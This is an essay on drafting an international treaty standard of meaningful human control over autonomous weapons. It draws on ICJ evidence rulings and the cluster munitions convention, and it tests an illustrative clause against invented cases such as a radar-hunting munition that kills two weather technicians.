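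States that have the power to inspect might not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has taken place. New verification agreements have also become rare. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Gubrud and Altmann argue that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, including the one on blinding lasers. That is encouraging, but a breach of the laser ban is easier to prove because a doctor can examine the injury. A victim's injuries would not show whether a human had approved the attack.

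Investigators may learn more from a single accident. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures, including an error in an automated decision aid and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Britain, which had lost one of the aircraft, published findings in 2004. But Britain was an American ally, and an enemy could hardly expect the same cooperation.

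Civilian victims may never learn that software was involved. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes how The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in an American strike in Iraq in 2024. They identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. A secret investigation may still lead an armed force to correct a fault, but other governments cannot rely on findings they haven't seen.

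### When one side holds the evidence

The ICJ can ask a government for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot seize the documents. It faced this problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines.

In 1949 the Court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof. But because that control made direct evidence hard to get, Britain could rely more freely on inference. The facts had to lead logically to a single conclusion and leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts reported that its lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines there. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and held it responsible for failing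 to warn the ships.

The technicians' country might use the same approach by proving that the weather radar arrived three hours before the launch and inferring that the staff had not checked the area since. But the staff might have checked an hour before the launch and missed the radar, so the facts allow more than one conclusion. The inference would be stronger if the launching force had only one operator and twenty munitions had each hit a different transmitter within two seconds of finding it.

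Pleading secrecy has done governments little harm at the ICJ. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Serbia had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's documents, and Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full versions. The Court declined, noting that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the ICTY. It acknowledged Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not say that it had drawn any. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised this in his dissent.

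The standard of proof may be more favourable to a complainant. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but for the allegation that it had breached its duty to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. A claim that a staff relied on an old check is much less serious than either, so judges would probably accept weaker evidence. They would require stronger evidence for a claim that the commander had deliberately attacked the technicians. A criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

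A later case could help more. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, and Guinea claimed that officials had denied him the procedures he was owed. In 2010 the ICJ said that a claimant cannot generally be expected to prove that something was not done, because a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed the procedure. A lack of human control is just as hard to prove from outside, and a government that says its operator reviewed the target ought to have a log. But the Court added that failing to produce such proof does not always establish a breach, since this depends largely on the nature of the obligation. An armed force might claim, sometimes truthfully, that its log was destroyed in an attack.

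## What wording would make the standard workable?

An armed force can keep useful records only if it knows what to record. If a treaty required only "meaningful human control", a force might log every button press but not when anyone last checked the area for civilians. A duty to make that check shortly before launch would be easier to obey, and compliance would be easier to prove or disprove afterwards.

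Drafters could word the obligation in roughly four ways, and they could combine them. The table applies each to the invented radar mission, in which a munition killed two weather technicians because the staff relied on a six-hour-old check.

| Design | What the treaty would say | Who decides whether the check was recent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare duty | Keep meaningful human control | The launching state, unless other parties or a tribunal disagree |
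| Duty with minimum measures | Keep such control, and at least check the area, set limits and be able to deactivate the weapon | The same, but the state cannot deny that it had to check |
| Duty to control effects, with bans | Control what the weapon does, and never use one whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Whoever applies existing IHL |
| Fixed technical limits | Search no more than a set area for a set time, after a check no older than a set age | The negotiators, in advance |

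### A bare duty

The bare duty is the easiest wording for states to agree to. A tribunal could still review what a government did under it, as the ICJ reviewed Japan's whaling permits, but it would first have to work out what people were supposed to control. Crootof lists five aspects of an attack: why someone or something is a target, how the attacker uses force, whom it harms, when and where. Control is also divided among people, since one officer sets the rules of engagement, another orders the attack and a third carries it out. In the radar mission, people decided why to attack, and roughly where and when, but not what the munition would hit, so the government could truthfully say that humans had controlled most of the attack.

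A vague phrase may be more useful for starting negotiations than for ending them. In February 2007, governments that wanted a treaty on cluster munitions declared in Oslo that they would ban those "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introductory note for the UN by Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, says that some objected to "unacceptable" because it implied that other harm was acceptable. The treaty they adopted fifteen months later defined the banned weapons with numbers, so nobody had to decide what was unacceptable.

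### Fixed technical limits

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) covers those whose explosive submunitions weigh less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition if it has all five of these characteristics:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
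- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out and leaves it inoperable.

A munition must meet all the criteria to be exempt. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?*, one that meets only four is still a cluster munition under the convention. A shell with two five-kilogram submunitions that meet the other criteria is exempt. It would be illegal with ten of the same submunitions, or with nine that weighed exactly four kilograms each.

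Because the test is this precise, an inspector with the design documents can apply most of it by counting and weighing, and a government cannot escape it by saying it reads the treaty differently. National legislators can also copy it. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) repeats the five criteria almost word for word.

But a number helps only if it measures the right thing. States that wanted to keep cluster munitions proposed a reliability limit instead, such as a failure rate below one per cent. Riordan recounts the reply that tests rarely resemble combat, where bomblets catch in foliage or land on soft ground. Even a true failure rate of one per cent would have been too high for a large bombardment. Up to four million bomblets fell on Lebanon in 2006, so one per cent could have left 40,000 unexploded.

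The exemption also shows what precise criteria can miss, since none of the five requires a submunition to distinguish armoured vehicles from civilian ones. The negotiators were worried about wide-area effects and unexploded remnants, so they counted a submunition's ability to find its own target in its favour. They had in mind advanced weapons that sense and destroy armoured vehicles, which closely resemble the sensor-fused munitions that the organisation Article 36 used in 2013 to illustrate the loss of human control.

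Fixed limits are better suited to a weapon's features, such as a submunition's weight or whether a weapon has a means of deactivation, than to the way people use it. Those features stay the same wherever the weapon is used, but the danger of a two-hour search depends on what is in the area.

Precise limits may also keep states out. If a treaty limited searches to ten minutes, a government that owned radar-hunting munitions could not sign and then claim that a two-hour search was under meaningful control. Riordan notes that several militarily important states stayed outside the cluster munitions convention, although 84 had joined by March 2014. The convention's supporters say that the ban has stigmatised the weapons even among states that have not joined, and about 130 countries condemned Syria for using them. Such pressure has some value, but condemnation did not stop the Syrian government.

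### Minimum measures, and why some states want them optional

The December 2025 text by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) is a ready model for a general duty with minimum measures. It gives a non-exhaustive list ("inter alia") of measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control. A treaty could say that states *shall* take *at least* these measures, so that they could do more but could not omit any on the list.

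Several governments resisted this even in a non-binding report. According to a United Nations transcript, Canada said that the right measures depend on the context and that states must be able to respond to their own circumstances. The objection has some force, because a navy and an infantry unit do not need the same limits. But a duty to set a limit can let the commander choose what it is. A ship's captain could set a running time of three days and an infantry officer ten minutes, and both would comply. The ICRC pointed out in the same debate that the measures also reflect what armed forces already do with weapons of all kinds.

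A better reason for caution is that some measures do not suit some weapons. Nobody can recall a shell, for example. The December text offers self-destruction as an alternative, but this is too lenient, since a munition that destroys itself after two hours can still hit the technicians during the first hour. Drafters could avoid both problems by making the required power to intervene depend on the changes that users ought to expect, so that a weapon that flies for a few seconds would rarely need it.

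Some governments would resist a mandatory list of minimum measures, even a practical one, because others could then accuse them of omitting a measure they had promised. Supporters want the list to be mandatory for the same reason. No wording will satisfy a government that does not want to be open to that accusation.

The measures would also contain vague words. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" in September 2026, explaining that the old wording was unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" is hardly more precise about how large a change has to be.

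### Controlling effects and banning the worst weapons

The ICRC favours a treaty that would first ban the autonomous weapons that are hardest to control and then restrict the rest, an approach it described to the expert group as a "layered response". It wants users to control a weapon's effects. In its position paper, the ICRC says that users must satisfy themselves beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The commander of the radar mission would therefore have had to ask what else in 400 square kilometres might transmit a similar signal in the next two hours.

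This design does not outlaw every projectile that nobody can call back, and it permits the same mission over an empty desert. It needs both of its parts. The December text would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. After the technicians' deaths, the government could argue that this prohibition did not apply because its staff could have anticipated the strike but failed to telephone the weather service. A positive duty to control effects covers that kind of carelessness.

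In August 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to add two provisions, arguing that without them the draft did too little about the specific risks of autonomous weapons. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording is close to the usual treaty definition of a mine, so military lawyers already know how to apply much of it.

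The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may not detect the change. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire such weapons. A ban on using autonomous weapons against people would affect products already on the market, unlike the ban on blinding lasers. Of 24 loitering munitions in a catalogue discussed in an ICRC blog post (2023), 14 had target profiles for attacking people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

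The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, use or intended use, such as a bridge on a supply route or a school that soldiers have turned into a barracks. These objects can lose that status while a weapon is in the air. The rule would prohibit an armed force from sending a munition to find and attack buses, even if the force believed most of them were carrying soldiers.

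Neither addition would clearly have saved the weather technicians. A radio signal, not a person, triggered the munition, and its commander meant it to attack military radars. The families could argue that a profile that also matches weather radars is not restricted to military objectives by nature, but the government would reply that the rule concerns what people aim at. The ICRC's longer list of proposals would have helped more, because it would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects and require effective supervision and a way to intervene in time.

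Human Rights Watch wants much the same mixture of prohibitions and positive duties. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), its statement from the last week of the talks, Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep the requirement that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Human Rights Watch also wanted the bans to cover weapons that target people, but was willing to leave this for treaty negotiations. Bans are easier to check and to turn into crimes, while positive duties govern lawful weapons that somebody might use badly.

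### A floor under the standard

A strict duty of control could sometimes make war more dangerous for civilians. Crootof describes a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The pilot can look at the target and turn back, so a strict definition of control would favour the bomber. But the munition may be more accurate and need less explosive force.

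Suppose the commander expects the munition to kill one civilian and the bomber five. The duty of precautions requires attackers to choose the means that will do less harm to civilians, if feasible. But if a treaty had banned the munition because nobody could recall it, the commander could argue that the bomber was the least harmful means available. The ban would then put four more civilians at risk, even though it was meant to protect them. The commander could also call off the attack, but the treaty's drafters should not rely on that.

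Crootof therefore proposes an "interpretive floor", under which meaningful human control may add to the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions but should not be read to conflict with them or weaken the protection they give. This rule is sensible, and drafters could write it into the treaty instead of leaving it to interpretation.

Drafters should be careful about how far the floor extends. Crootof would also reject any definition that puts control ahead of soldiers' safety. But nearly every form of control carries some risk for the soldiers who exercise it. A radio link can reveal an operator's location, and a crew that waits for approval may be hit first. If the floor protected the attacker's own forces as fully as civilians, a government could cite these risks to avoid almost any control measure. The three existing duties don't give those forces equal protection, because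 risks to them matter mainly in deciding what is feasible.

A government might also misuse the floor in the name of protecting civilians, by claiming that its software makes fewer mistakes than people and that human control would therefore lead to more deaths. This may be true of some weapons, but the government should have to make the claim about a particular choice in a particular attack, as in the example of the bomber, and provide evidence for it.

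### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration, not a proposal by any state or organisation. It combines a general duty with minimum measures and defines control by its effects. Its test of material ability and its open list of indicators come from command responsibility.

> 1. Each party shall ensure that people keep meaningful human control over every attack in which its forces use an autonomous weapon.
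> 2. Control is meaningful only if the people responsible for the attack have the material ability to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as international humanitarian law requires.
> 3. In every attack, those people shall at least:
>    (a) know which people and civilian objects the weapon could mistake for a target;
>    (b) limit its targets, area, running time and number of strikes;
>    (c) check the area for civilians and civilian objects as shortly before activation as feasible;
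>    (d) be able to learn of, and act on, any reasonably foreseeable change that would make a strike unlawful.
> 4. Whether those people had material ability depends on all the circumstances, including the age of their information, the time they had for each decision, how the weapon responded to commands in realistic tests, and whether they could refuse a target and had ever done so. No single indicator is decisive.
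> 5. What is feasible depends on the choices open to the party, starting with its choice of weapon.
> 6. This article adds to the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. It does not excuse a breach of those duties or require any choice that they forbid.

Paragraph 5 deals with governments that buy munitions without a radio link, and paragraph 6 is a narrow version of Crootof's floor.

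The clause would work better with a procedure for parties to question each other's compliance. Under Article 8 of the cluster munitions convention, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. The other state has 28 days to provide all the information that would help clarify the matter. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. The meeting cannot convict anyone, but the indicators in paragraph 4 would at least let the complainant ask specific questions, such as how old the staff's information was. The convention also bans reservations, and a similar ban in a control treaty would stop a state from joining while excluding paragraph 3.

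### The weather-radar strike

On the original facts, the state breached the clause twice. Paragraph 3(a) requires the staff to know that the munition could mistake a weather radar for a military one, and nobody did. The state also breached paragraph 3(c), because the staff could have checked the area again shortly before the launch but did not. A tribunal could find both breaches without deciding whether six hours is always too long.

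Now suppose no later check was feasible, because the area was deep in enemy territory and the last reconnaissance flight had returned six hours earlier. The staff would have complied with paragraph 3(c), but they might have lacked the material ability to anticipate what the munition would hit. The clause makes the age of the information relevant but does not set how much weight it carries, so two careful tribunals could disagree.

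If the weather service arrived ten minutes after the launch, paragraph 3(d) would determine whether the launch complied. If the visit was reasonably foreseeable, the commander would have needed either a way to find out about it and call off the munition, or a search short enough that a visit during it was unlikely. If the visit was a freak event, the launch would comply. For cases in between, the clause doesn't say how likely a change has to be before users must prepare for it.

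### The ship's gun

Guns like Phalanx also have to satisfy the clause. So do radar-homing missiles and some anti-armour weapons, because, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, the usual broad definitions of an autonomous weapon cover them too. A clause that Phalanx could not satisfy would probably outlaw many other weapons.

IHL counts defensive fire as an attack, so the crew has the same duties as the commander of the radar mission. Before switching the gun to automatic, they would need to know which aircraft it might mistake for a missile, restrict the sector it covers and check the airspace. Paragraph 3(d) would not require a means of stopping a four-second interception, because the crew can seldom foresee a relevant change in that time. They would still have to be able to switch the gun off when an airliner is due. Crews can generally do this already. The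 ICRC says that users of such systems can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

The clause therefore permits the gun in its normal role but forbids leaving it on automatic all night beside a busy flight path with nobody watching the radar. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye wanted the September report to leave room for autonomous self-protection within limits that people had authorised. It might well accept this result, then, although it opposes a binding instrument.

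The clause does not settle what the crew should do if a missile attack begins while an airliner is passing close behind the missiles. If they switch off the gun, the ship may sink, and if they leave it on, they may kill the passengers. They have full control in the sense of paragraph 2. A duty of control can ensure that someone is able to make this decision, but the right decision depends on proportionality and precautions.

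### Approving targets in rapid succession

Suppose software proposes targets for armed drones and an operator approves 120 targets in an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If the system could also attack with the approval step switched off, it meets the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon. The clause would then apply, and the outcome would depend on the indicators in paragraph 4.

If the screen shows only the words "match found" and the operator has orders to approve at least 100 targets an hour, the state is in breach. If the operator is only confirming that no civilians have arrived since analysts examined the file, 30 seconds may be enough. The difficult case is an operator who sees a clear video, rejects one target in forty and cannot know how many of the approved targets were wrong. The clause specifies what a tribunal should examine but leaves it to decide whether the state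 is in breach. A compulsory minimum of two minutes per target would give a definite answer, but a state could meet it even if the operator's screen showed nothing useful.

The clause does not apply if the software can only recommend targets. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover the usual example of control that is not meaningful, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

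Crootof has suggested closing the gap by treating a weapon as "effectively autonomous" if its operator lacks the time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. Drafters could add that an approval counts as human intervention only if the person giving it had the material ability to assess the target and refuse it. Many governments would object that this brings office software into a treaty about weapons. Even the ICRC's position paper leaves decision-support tools out of its definition. The addition would also make it harder to know in advance which systems the treaty covers, since coverage of the same software could depend on whether its operators were too busy to assess each target.

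### Why the crime needs its own article

The clause binds states and should not create a criminal offence, because an open list of indicators is hard to reconcile with the principle of legality. If one text had to serve both purposes, negotiators would probably narrow the duty until their own soldiers were safe from prosecution, which would weaken states' obligations.

The cluster munitions convention separates the obligations of states from the criminal liability of individuals. In Article 1, each state promises never to use, make or transfer the weapons. Article 9 then requires it to pass laws, including criminal penalties, against people who do these things under its jurisdiction. Such laws are fairly easy to write when the prohibited object has a precise definition. The expert group's December text said that states must take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, but it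 didn't mention criminal penalties. A national legislator could not have copied its phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into a penal code with much confidence.

A separate offence could be much narrower than the duty. For example, it could apply only to someone who activates an autonomous weapon knowing that nobody has limited its targets, area or running time. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could also become a crime with little rewriting, as the ban on blinding lasers did.

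Under such an offence, the commander of the radar mission would be innocent because the munition had all three limits, but the state would still have breached its duty to check the area. Separating individual guilt from state responsibility would also protect the operator who approves 120 targets an hour. Crootof calls someone in that position a "human rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat. The operator did not choose the screen, the pace or the quota. If a legislature wanted to punish someone for those choices, it could create a further offence for the officer who made them.
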